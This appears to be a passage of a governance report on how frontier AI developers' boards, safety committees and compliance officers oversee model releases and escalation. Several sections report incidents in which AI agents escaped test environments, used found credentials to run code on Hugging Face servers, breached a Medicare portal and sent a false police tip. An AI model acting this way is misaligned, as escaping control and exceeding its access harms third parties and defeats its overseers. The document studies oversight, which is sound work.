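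These rules cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A sales engineer who notices the forgotten exemption may not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law still applies. An employee can report a danger of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An employee can also report a breach of SB 53, which includes a company's failure to follow its own framework. The second ground is far easier to use, because the employee only has to point to a skipped step.

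A detailed framework therefore also gives staff more to report and the state more to penalise. A promise to tell the board "within one day" is much easier to break than a promise to tell it "as appropriate", so lawyers will usually prefer the second wording. A board can keep the one-day rule in an internal policy instead, but then breaking it may not breach the law.

### What developers have put in writing

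Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means a framework doesn't mention the subject, and 100% means it meets the highest standard. The median company scored 18% overall, and scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The median governance score was 20%. A company that copied the best provision in any of the twelve frameworks for each governance criterion would score 75%, which Stelling and colleagues call the peer ceiling.

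| Governance element | Highest score | The other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for release decisions | 75% (six companies) | Four more scored at least 50% |
| Escalation procedures | 75% (Nvidia) | Five scored 10% or less |
| Executive risk officer | 75% (Anthropic) | Eight scored 0% |
| Board risk committee | 90% (OpenAI and Naver) | Nine scored 10% or less |
| Internal audit | 50% (Microsoft) | Seven scored 0% |

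Most companies have written down how they decide to release a model, but far fewer have written down who checks the decision. The gap between the median and the peer ceiling is wider for governance than for any other part of the study. Stelling and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that AI developers could adopt risk committees and internal auditors now, since banks and nuclear operators have had them for decades, whereas nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks.

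The study scored published text, not practice, so a company with strong private procedures but a short public document would get a low score, while one could get a high score and still ignore its own promises. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the report on test results that its framework promised. The scores also measure whether a procedure exists, not how good it is. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came second on governance with 38%.

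The scores are also getting old. They cover Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which compares eight companies with the governance measures in the EU code, is no newer. It lists no frameworks for three of them, the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

### Three failures of escalation in 2026

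*OpenAI çalışanları güvenlik risklerine karşı uyarmış*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Dünya, summarises OpenAI's own review of an incident in July 2026, when the company was testing its models' capabilities. An AI agent got past the limits of the test and reached the internet. One agent found 14 credentials that could open the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and passed them to other agents. The agents then ran code on Hugging Face's servers and accessed private data.

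Months before, two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives to warn that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times report. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees say the company added no security measures. OpenAI told the Times that it takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* notes that the story appeared just as the companies were signing the accord.

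The employees had raised their concern with people who could act on it but who were also trying to keep to the release schedule. Under the invented policy, the compliance officer would have received the same warning, and any objection to the executives' answer would have reached a director within a day. SB 53 is much less certain to have helped, because the duty to share reports with directors applies to those made through the anonymous channel, and an email to an executive may not count.

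A quarterly report can also arrive too late. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in the weeks before the breach, OpenAI missed further signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from test environments. A director who learned of this at the next quarterly meeting could only have asked what went wrong. An escape from a test environment should reach the board safety committee on the day staff discover it.

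In the SaferAI study, OpenAI had one of the two best scores for board committees, but it scored 0% for internal audit and 25% for protecting staff who speak up. One incident can't validate a scoring method, but it is a reason not to treat a good committee score as evidence that bad news reaches the committee.

Another case concerns how long a developer takes to tell the people affected. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, and the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

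Neither borrowed template handles a breach like this well. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California within 15 days, but the definition mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, so a minor breach would probably fall outside it. The EU code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but "serious" is open to interpretation, and the five days begin only when the company learns that its model was involved. A board can set a lower threshold for reporting in its own policy, for example by requiring staff to tell both the committee and the system's owner within three days whenever a model enters a system without permission, however small the damage.

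A deadline of that kind would not have helped in the third case, because it starts only when the incident is discovered. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam, and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic had scored 90% in the SaferAI study for protecting staff who speak up, but such protection can't help until someone notices the problem.

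After each incident, directors should ask how long it took to discover the event and how long it then took to report it. If discovery was slow, the company needs better monitoring of its models. If reporting was slow, someone is holding back bad news or the policy doesn't make clear who has to report it.

### Paperwork, delay and rules that go out of date

The main argument against leaving such policies to management, as most of the twelve frameworks appear to do, is that managers can waive rules they wrote themselves. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations*, judges sentenced 36 organisations under the standard rules for fines in the 2025 fiscal year. In 24 of them, all with at least ten employees, a person with substantial authority had taken part in the offence, condoned it or deliberately ignored it. The sample contains only convicted organisations, so it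 can't show how common this is elsewhere, but it suggests that people need a way to report concerns without going through the manager in charge.

In the same figures, only one of the 36 organisations had a programme that counted as effective, which seems to support critics who say that compliance programmes turn into paperwork. Most programmes may exist only on paper and fail when a judge examines them. But it may also be that good programmes prevent crimes, so companies that have them seldom appear in court. The figures aren't enough to show which explanation is right, especially since two-thirds of all the organisations sentenced that year had fewer than 50 employees.

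The objection should be taken seriously, because AmSouth had a large compliance department that still failed to pass on warnings about a fraud. Directors can look for signs of the problem in their own company. If management has approved every exception, the compliance officer has never objected and no test result has delayed a launch, the procedure is probably not affecting decisions. A longer policy won't fix that, and may make it worse by giving staff more forms to fill in.

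The second objection is that procedures slow down urgent decisions. OpenAI's executives gave essentially this answer to their employees. It has some force, since a developer that is weeks late may lose customers to a less careful competitor. But a policy can let a single engineer stop a test or take a model offline without asking anyone, and reserve the full procedure for releases and exemptions. Rules written in advance also save time in an emergency. The EU code gives a company two days to report that its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, which is hard to do if staff first have to work out who should write the report. In its framework, which scored highest for escalation, Nvidia promises regular drills to test its emergency plans.

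Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed the company to lower its required protections if a competitor developed the same dangerous ability without equivalent safeguards, and Google DeepMind's framework also allowed comparisons with competitors. There may be good reasons to use such a clause, but doing so affects how much risk the company accepts, so the board should make that decision, not a manager whose launch depends on it.

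The objection that rules go out of date is the strongest of the three. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a dilemma for lawmakers, who may entrench rules that don't work if they act early and may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Boards face a smaller version of this dilemma. OpenAI used the model at the centre of the Hugging Face breach only for research, so a procedure triggered by a proposed release would not have covered it. SB 53 already requires large developers to address the risks of using models internally, but a board that copied an older framework could easily have missed those risks.

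Frequent revision is the obvious remedy, but it can also be used to weaken the rules. Google DeepMind's 2025 update replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". xAI changed "would" to "may" in several commitments the same year. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for either change. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally and published its reasons at length.

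A board can allow for both problems by treating the parts of its policy differently. Tests for dangerous abilities may need to change every few months, and managers should be free to replace them. The rules on who makes decisions and what managers must report to the directors can stay the same for years. Managers can tighten a threshold on their own authority, but the directors should vote on any proposal to loosen one or to shorten the list of events that managers must report, and should publish their reasons.

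## Board safety committees and their independence

Under the invented release policy, the chair of the board safety committee learns of a filter exemption within a day. The chair can use that report only if they understand it, have someone to check it and are able to refuse. The accord asks for an independent committee of directors, which its signatories aim to convene by 31 January 2027. A company could meet that aim with a committee that lacks all three.

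### What a committee needs to work

A committee has only the powers the board gives it, usually in a charter. A good charter lists the decisions the committee oversees, the reports managers must send it and the actions it can take alone. A charter that covers only "releases" would leave out research models like the one at the centre of the Hugging Face breach.

Directors serve part-time, so the committee needs a few staff who work for it and not for management. In the example, the volunteers who used the model did 27% better than those with a search engine. Most directors would accept that figure, but an analyst with access to the test logs could ask whether the volunteers had enough time to learn to use the model, since a longer test might have shown a larger advantage. The committee also needs its own budget. Otherwise it has to ask the chief executive for money to hire a specialist who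 may advise against the chief executive's launch.

The committee should be able to meet the compliance officer, the head of internal audit and the outside auditor without other managers present, and employees should be able to write to it directly, so that a warning like the one from OpenAI's two employees reaches the committee and not only the executives.

Finally, the charter should state whether the committee can delay or stop a release. An advisory committee can only ask the full board to act, which may take weeks. A committee with the power to stop a release can act itself, but the release goes ahead if the committee does nothing. If the committee has an approval right, the release waits until it agrees. An approval right suits part-time directors better, because managers who want to launch then have a reason to answer their questions quickly.

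### Four kinds of independence

Directors can be independent in some senses but not others. Directors with no management role do not have to judge a boss's decisions, and those with no financial tie to the company earn nothing extra when a model launches on time. Directors with their own sources of information can learn of a skipped test from someone other than the manager who skipped it, and those protected from removal can keep their seats after voting against a launch.

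Suppose a retired biology professor joins the safety committee of an AI developer's board. The company would call her independent because she has never worked there and owns none of its shares. But she hears about its safety tests only from the head of research, so she'll probably learn little. The founder holds most of the shareholder votes and can drop her at the next annual election, so she knows she may lose her seat if she votes against the founder's wishes.

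Stock exchange rules deal with the first two kinds much better than the others. Nasdaq, whose rules apply to Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company Alphabet, sets tests that any director must pass to count as independent, and stricter rules for the audit committee.

| Kind of independence | Any independent director | Audit committee |
|---|---|---|
| No management role | Has not worked for the company in the past three years | Has also not helped prepare its accounts in that time |
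| No financial tie | Receives at most $120,000 a year besides board fees, with limits on dealings between the company and the director's own firm | Receives no consulting or advisory fees at all |
| Own sources of information | Meets regularly with other independent directors, without managers | Hires its own advisers at the company's expense, oversees the outside auditor and receives staff complaints about accounting |
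| Protection from removal | None | None |

The limits on business dealings are generous. A director's firm can pay the company up to 5% of the company's revenue, so a bank's chief executive could count as an independent director of a developer with $20 billion in revenue while the bank paid it almost $1 billion a year. Directors can also own shares, since exchanges want them to protect shareholders from managers and owning shares gives them a reason to. But directors on a safety committee have to resist pressure to launch early, and some of that pressure comes from shareholders.

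Nasdaq exempts a "controlled company", in which one person or group holds more than half the votes for directors, from the rule that most directors must be independent. No exchange rule requires a safety committee. A company could close much of this gap without a change in the law by applying the audit committee rules to its safety committee.

### Independence and technical knowledge

A strict independence rule would exclude many of the people best able to judge a test for dangerous abilities, including former employees of developers and anyone who owns shares in one.

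OpenAI's committee leans towards technical expertise. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor of machine learning, and Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, led the company's alignment research from 2017 to 2021. Christiano left long enough ago to satisfy a three-year cooling-off rule, but he is also a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government body that tests frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, says he will recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, so the government will lose his help with evaluations.

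*Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL, lists the members of Anthropic's safety and risk committee as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drugmaker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is an AI researcher, but Narasimhan knows how a company takes a risky product through years of trials before it can sell it, which is close to what the committee has to judge. Similarly, the trust that appoints most of Anthropic's directors added Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi writes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

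A company that has to choose between independence and technical expertise on its safety committee should probably favour independence. The committee can hire staff for technical advice, but its members have to be willing to say no themselves. At least one member still needs to be able to tell when the staff are wrong.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created the committee in May 2024. Earlier that month Jan Leike, one of the company's safety leaders, had resigned and written that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of the committee's first members, so he was overseeing his own decisions. In September 2024 he left, Kolter became chair, and the board set out the committee's authority in a written resolution.

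A year later OpenAI moved its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to object in return for commitments from OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists these commitments, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives them in nearly the same form.

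OpenAI's safety committee belongs to the nonprofit's board, not the company's. The nonprofit's main power over the company is to appoint and remove its directors, which is a clumsy way to delay the release of a single model. The nonprofit and the company therefore agreed to sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can also require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

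OpenAI's directors must also decide safety matters on narrower grounds than other boards. Under the company's charter, its directors may consider only the mission in these decisions, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people, benefits all of humanity. They may not give weight, on behalf of shareholders, to an estimate of what a delay would cost, like the one the hypothetical Developer C's committee read before it approved a release. A director could still argue that humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead of careless rivals and earns the money to do so. But that director would have to defend the claim that an early launch is good for humanity, which is harder than pointing to lost revenue.

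Under the agreements, Kolter may not sit on the company's board. He can attend all meetings of the board and its committees, and he receives the same information as the directors, including any additional safety information. He therefore learns of problems when the directors do, but these rights don't help him if managers keep a problem from the board.

To get its own information, the committee depends on a separate clause that requires the company to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff, technology and other support it reasonably needs. If they disagree about the amount, the nonprofit's board decides. However, almost the same people sit on both boards, so the directors who would have to demand more staff for the committee also run the company that would supply them. Both states tried to reduce this overlap by requiring that, within a year, a second director besides Kolter serve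 only on the nonprofit's board.

Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had formally requested two delays, that its requests for more data had held up other models "many other times", and that nobody at the company had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and policy specialists from two advocacy groups, reported the testimony in its detailed review of the agreements, published in September. The testimony is good evidence that the committee affects release dates, but without the reasons for the delays or their length, it is little help in judging whether the committee could stop a launch that the company badly wanted.

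The rest of the review is more critical. OpenAI's incident responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity test on 27 June 2026 but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company patched it and resumed the tests three days later. The attack on Hugging Face followed. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee about these events at the time. The agreements were meant to bring such safety decisions under the committee's oversight.

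The review also found no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help the committee oversee the company, although it has hired people to give out grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". OpenAI has not published the resolution that defines the committee's authority or explained which decisions count as "safety and security". Two directors who joined both boards in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are OpenAI customers. Under the agreements, the company's board decides for itself whether such a relationship compromises a director's judgment. Both men would probably also pass Nasdaq's independence test, which has little to do with safety.

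Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule because of the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. The evidence for that rating is thin, because a failed test environment doesn't show what directors considered. The same rating for the duty to supply staff has better support, though the nonprofit could have staff it hasn't announced.

Christiano's appointment has since met one of the review's criticisms in practice, that only Kolter sat on the nonprofit's board without also sitting on the company's. Christiano will attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. His appointment satisfies Delaware's condition. California's version refers to a "current" director of the nonprofit, which on a strict reading means someone who was already a director in October 2025, but his appointment fulfils the clause's purpose. OpenAI has also assigned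 the committee to oversee its investigation into the breach.

Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, avoids vouching for OpenAI's practices. He puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three, and he doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He wants outsiders to judge developers by results they can verify. That standard is sensible for the safety committee too, but OpenAI publishes too little about the committee for anyone to apply it.

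The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, names the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant alongside the company. It alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. A part-time safety committee with no analysts could not investigate all of those incidents. Managers would have to choose which ones to send it, so the committee would depend on the judgment of the people it oversees.

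In October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the committee and two other bodies at the company. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking information to the press or working with outsiders beyond their mandates. They warn that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak up, and they ask for clear rules on working with outside safety organisations. The letter gives only their side, and OpenAI may have had good reasons for dismissing them. Still, the committee is poorly placed to judge a dispute if it first hears of it after the employees have gone. A charter could require managers to notify the committee before dismissing senior safety staff.

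### Anthropic after its share listing

Anthropic gave an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a special share that lets it appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. The trust is designed to have five trustees with no financial stake. Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the public benefit form alone doesn't make directors answerable to the public. Trust appointees became a majority of the board in April 2026, when Narasimhan joined.

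Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and the public can buy most of the company. But its seven founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). A company they formed together holds these votes as a single special share in Anthropic, and a majority of the founders decides how to vote it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

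Suppose the trustees believe that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is about to release a dangerous model. They can't dismiss him, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, and their share gives them no vote on the release. They can ask the four directors they appointed to act, and replace any who refuse. Those four could then outvote the other three. But some board decisions require more than a simple majority, and it is unclear who has the final say on releasing a model. Kevin Frazier, a law specialist whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board. This process might work over months, but it would be slow if the launch were planned for next week.

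The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can lose their power. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who worked on the trust, describes a check on the trustees by a supermajority of shareholders, with a threshold that rises as the technology becomes more powerful. thezvi reads the share prospectus as now letting the founders overrule the trust if they have the employees' support.

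This moves the threat from outside investors to people who know the models well and have repeatedly said they worry about them. But founders and employees also own many shares, and each founder kept more than 230 million after the listing, worth tens of billions of dollars. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which weakens the financial tie without removing it. Trustees also serve terms of only one year, which makes it easier to replace weak members but gives little protection to a trustee who has just annoyed colleagues. Yoshino and Lemos (2026) complain in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that the trust's governing agreement is not public.

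The safety and risk committee has two members who don't work for Anthropic, but they may still not be independent of its share price. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists a proposed purchase of $3 million in shares by Liddell. A charitable fund set up by Reed Hastings, the lead independent director, expressed interest in buying up to $300 million. Neither purchase would break an exchange rule, and Hastings isn't on the safety committee. But a safety committee member who sells or never buys shares is easier to trust when a delay would cut the share price, and Anthropic already applies that standard to its trustees.

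Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a controlled company because the trust elects most of the board. Anthropic uses the exemption that comes with this status to place Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on its nominations and corporate governance committee. Such committees usually recommend who sits on the board's other committees. The trust can keep a director on the board, but if Anthropic follows the usual practice, its president will have a say in whether that director stays on the safety committee.

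Directors may be better protected from removal later. Once most of the founders have left and their special share is gone, the board will divide into three groups of directors who serve three-year terms. Delaware law normally allows shareholders to remove directors on such a board only for cause. The longer term is an advantage for a director who has to block a profitable launch, though investors often dislike these boards because they make managers harder to replace.

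### Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX

Few of the other signatories had written much about board oversight before the accord. In the SaferAI study of 2025, at least three of the four scored 10% or less for a board risk committee. (The study assessed xAI, which has since become part of SpaceX.) Any of the companies may have formed a committee since then, or may form one by the end of January.

The most recent example is Google's parent company, Alphabet, which agreed in 2025 to create a board committee on risk and compliance and to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years, to settle a shareholder suit over its antitrust troubles. The committee's work is mainly legal, but Alphabet could add oversight of its frontier AI framework to the committee's charter. Meta has a committee for audit and risk, and a privacy committee that it created under a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission.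 Nvidia has had only the usual committees for audit, pay and nominations. It trains models but earns most of its money from selling chips to other developers, so its board may see AI safety largely as its customers' responsibility.

At three of the four companies, one or two people could remove any committee member at will. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold more than half the votes at Alphabet, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, and The Straits Times reports that SpaceX's share listing concentrated power in Musk. Meta's record suggests the danger of such control. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of opposing shareholders' attempts to raise the subject at its annual meetings.

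A controlling founder can also protect a committee. If Zuckerberg wanted one with real power, impatient investors couldn't vote it out. But the committee would keep its power only as long as he wanted it to, and it would be weakest in a dispute with him. By contrast, Jensen Huang holds a few percent of Nvidia's votes, so he can't dismiss a director alone, but the other shareholders could replace directors who held back profitable products.

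A board safety committee at Alphabet or SpaceX may be limited more by its information than by its votes. Directors of OpenAI and Anthropic can spend most of their time on AI models, but directors of Alphabet or SpaceX also have to oversee advertising or rockets, and the teams that test models work several layers below them. A committee at the parent company would need its own staff inside Google DeepMind or xAI to learn much beyond what managers chose to tell it.

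### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The nonprofit's directors then had full legal control of the company and no duty to earn profits for shareholders, and no court overruled them. Even so, within five days Altman was back in the job and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

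The OpenAI directors who removed Altman gave in to people with no formal power over the decision. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, and several venture capital firms pressed for his return. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). Many of them owned equity that might have lost most of its value. The directors could have refused to reinstate Altman, but they would have controlled a company with hardly any staff.

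Gioino reports on a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, who call this outcome "Ben & Jerry's risk". When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 these directors decided to end a licence in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and in 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream there, the opposite of what the directors had wanted. Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI, where Altman stayed while the safety-minded directors and several leading safety researchers left.

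Fried therefore thinks Anthropic's trust, as it stood before the listing, was better designed. Because investors could end it, trustees would avoid provoking them and so keep their influence. One objection is that trustees who back down whenever investors object will also back down over the release that matters most. Fried's argument is persuasive for everyday disputes about strategy, where moderate influence over many years is valuable, but weaker for a safety committee, which exists mainly for a few decisions that investors will dislike.

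The 2023 case also differs from a decision to delay a model. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not a safety concern, led to the dismissal, although some accounts mention safety too. The directors gave the public a one-line reason and no evidence. Staff were defending a popular leader and their own savings, and a rich company was ready to hire them all. A committee that postpones a launch for a month and shows staff a test result threatens them less directly. Kolter's account of two delays that met no resistance fits this. Employees may even side with the committee, since 394 people at OpenAI signed a 2026 petition for the industry to pace its development of AI.

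A long delay would be a much harder test of a safety committee's independence. Investors' leverage depends on how badly the company needs their money, and Anthropic is in a stronger position than OpenAI was. According to thezvi, it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026. But it has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, which it can pay for only if customers keep buying. A committee that stopped releases for a year would soon face pressure from lenders and suppliers as well as shareholders.

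Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, assured worried clients in 2023 that what happened at OpenAI could not happen at his company. He may have been right about its legal structure, but no charter can stop employees from resigning. The best a committee can do is prepare before a dispute, by keeping test results ready to show staff and planning how to run the company if its leaders leave. OpenAI's directors had apparently done little of this.

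### An outside body with binding decisions

Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos sit on the Oversight Board, which Meta launched in 2019 and which can overrule the company on whether a post stays online. They propose that AI developers submit some of their decisions to a similar outside body. Its members would serve fixed, staggered terms and could be removed only for cause, and the company could not take back their funding. They would come from many parts of the world, publish reasons for their rulings, and have a duty to act within a defined remit. The company would have to obey the body's binding decisions and reply publicly to its advice.

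Yoshino and Lemos report that the Oversight Board has made more than 200 decisions, which have bound Meta on the posts concerned, and more than 300 recommendations. By the Board's own count, Meta has adopted about three-quarters of the recommendations in whole or in part. Yoshino and Lemos have an interest in the model's success, and partial adoption can mean very little. But the record shows that a large company will obey an outside body on particular cases for years.

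Restoring a post, however, costs Meta almost nothing, while postponing a model could cost a developer billions of dollars, so the company would have much more reason to fight the ruling or withdraw from the arrangement. The outside body would also have less information. Its members can read a disputed post themselves, but to judge a release they would need confidential test results, security details and technical help within days. They would be more independent of management and better protected from removal than any board committee at the six signatories, but their sources of information would probably be worse.

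The proposal is more convincing for decisions that can wait. Directors could keep the power to approve or delay a model, and an outside body could later review how the company used an exemption or why it dismissed a safety researcher. The body would have access to the records and a duty to publish its findings. A developer that loosened its framework could be bound to accept the body's ruling on whether its stated reasons hold up. These rulings would cost the company far less than a blocked launch, and it would find it harder to justify ignoring them.

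## The senior compliance officer

Part-time directors and an outside review body cannot watch a developer day to day, so they depend on somebody inside the company whose full-time job is to check whether staff follow the safety rules. In the invented release policy, this person is the compliance officer.

Companies give the job different titles. Strictly speaking, a chief compliance officer checks whether staff follow the rules, while a chief risk officer judges how much danger the company is accepting and may object to a decision that breaks no rule. A frontier AI framework leaves so much to judgment that one person at an AI developer will probably have to do both jobs.

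### The officer's work and powers

Most of the work is routine. Compliance staff compare each release file with the test logs, remind engineers about exemptions that are due to expire, and tell researchers whether a model for internal use needs the same tests as one for sale. They also investigate reports from employees. An officer who discovers that the testers used an outdated version of a model would normally ask them to repeat the test, go to the head of research if they refuse, and then to the chair of the board safety committee if that fails.

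Deciding what the officer should be able to stop is harder. An officer with no power over a release can only write memos, which managers in a hurry can ignore. But an officer who must approve every release shares responsibility for each one, and will find it awkward to report later that a decision was wrong. One compromise is to let the officer delay a release for, say, three days while the committee chair reviews the objection. Managers then have a reason to settle the objection early, and the directors still make the final decision.

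### Chief executive, general counsel or board

In many companies the compliance officer reports to the general counsel, the company's chief lawyer. Both jobs involve reading rules closely, and a lawyer can often keep sensitive findings confidential. But the general counsel also has to defend the company. In the invented example, the officer wants to record that nobody is reviewing what the exempted customers ask the model. A careful lawyer may prefer that the officer raise this by phone, because a written objection would help shareholders in a later suit. When Pfizer paid $2.3 billion in 2009 to settle claims over illegal drug marketing, the US health department's inspector general made the company agree that its compliance officer would report to the chief executive and not work under the general counsel or the finance chief.

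Reporting to the chief executive gives the officer more influence with other managers. But the chief executive often wants a launch more than anyone else does, and also sets the officer's pay and budget. Reporting only to the board avoids this problem, but directors who meet a few times a year can't supervise the officer's daily work. Colleagues may also stop inviting the officer to the meetings where they make decisions.

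Banks usually combine reporting to the chief executive with reporting to the board. Federal Reserve rules require the chief risk officer of a large American banking group to report directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. How well this works depends mostly on who decides the officer's appointment, pay, budget and dismissal. If the chief executive decides all four, reporting to the board may mean only a quarterly slot on its agenda.

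### Protection from dismissal in EU law

Article 41 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online services, has one of the clearest rules on dismissing a compliance officer. It applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies can't remove the head of compliance without prior approval from the "management body", the people who direct the company. The head must be an independent senior manager who reports directly to that body and can warn it about risks and breaches. The compliance function must be independent of the company's operations and have enough authority, resources and access to the management body. The company must give regulators the head's name, and the head organises the outside audit that the Act requires.

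The weak point in Article 41 is the term "management body". EU banking law has an almost identical rule for a bank's head of risk, but it requires approval from the management body "in its supervisory function", meaning the directors who oversee the executives. Article 41 omits those words. The company with duties under the Act is also often an Irish subsidiary of an American group, and its board may consist largely of the group's own managers, who could lawfully approve the dismissal of an officer who had criticised their boss.

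A developer that borrows Article 41 should therefore give the decision to its board safety committee. It could also borrow from the 2015 governance principles of the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks. The principles recommend that a bank publicly disclose the removal of its chief risk officer and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. The board can still dismiss a poor officer, but it has to be ready to explain why.

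Article 41 of the Digital Services Act already requires Google and Meta to have compliance officers because of their platforms. Those officers monitor the companies' duties under the Act, which don't include following a frontier AI framework.

### Personal responsibility in the UK

Britain's Senior Managers Regime gives the compliance officer less protection but exposes executives to a greater risk of personal penalties. Parliament created it after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators struggled to penalise senior bankers who could claim they hadn't known about a problem or that a committee had made the decision. It has applied to banks since March 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms.

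Anyone taking up a senior role, such as chief executive, chief risk officer or head of compliance, needs approval from regulators. The firm files a statement of each person's responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in one manager's area, regulators can fine or ban that manager, provided they can show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The government abandoned an earlier plan that would have made managers prove they had taken such steps.

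The most relevant case for AI is that of TSB, a bank that moved its customers to a new computer system in April 2018 and left many of them unable to use their accounts. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure that the bank's IT supplier was ready. A head of research who accepted the testers' word without asking which version of the model they had tested would be in a similar position.

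Regulators have fined few senior managers, and the fines are small beside a top banker's pay. Barclays' chief executive, Jes Staley, paid a fine of £642,430 in 2018 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter, and kept his job. But the regime has the advantage that a firm must write down who is responsible for what before anything goes wrong. The list includes the executives who run the business as well as the compliance officer who checks on them.

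### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

The closest equivalent at a frontier developer is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, every version of the company's framework from the first, in September 2023, through May 2025 included a commitment to appoint one. The February 2026 rewrite kept the post.

Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the senior compliance officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts, oversees whether the policy has enough resources, handles reports of breaches, interprets unclear passages and proposes changes. The May 2025 version gave the officer a seventh duty, to tell the board promptly about any breach that posed a material risk.

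| Subject | May 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The officer's mandate | Reducing catastrophic risk, mainly through the policy | Implementing the policy |
| Decisions on risk | Chief executive and officer decide whether safeguards are sufficient, and tell the board and the trust before going ahead | Chief executive and officer approve each risk report and the plans that follow from it, then promptly tell the board and the trust |
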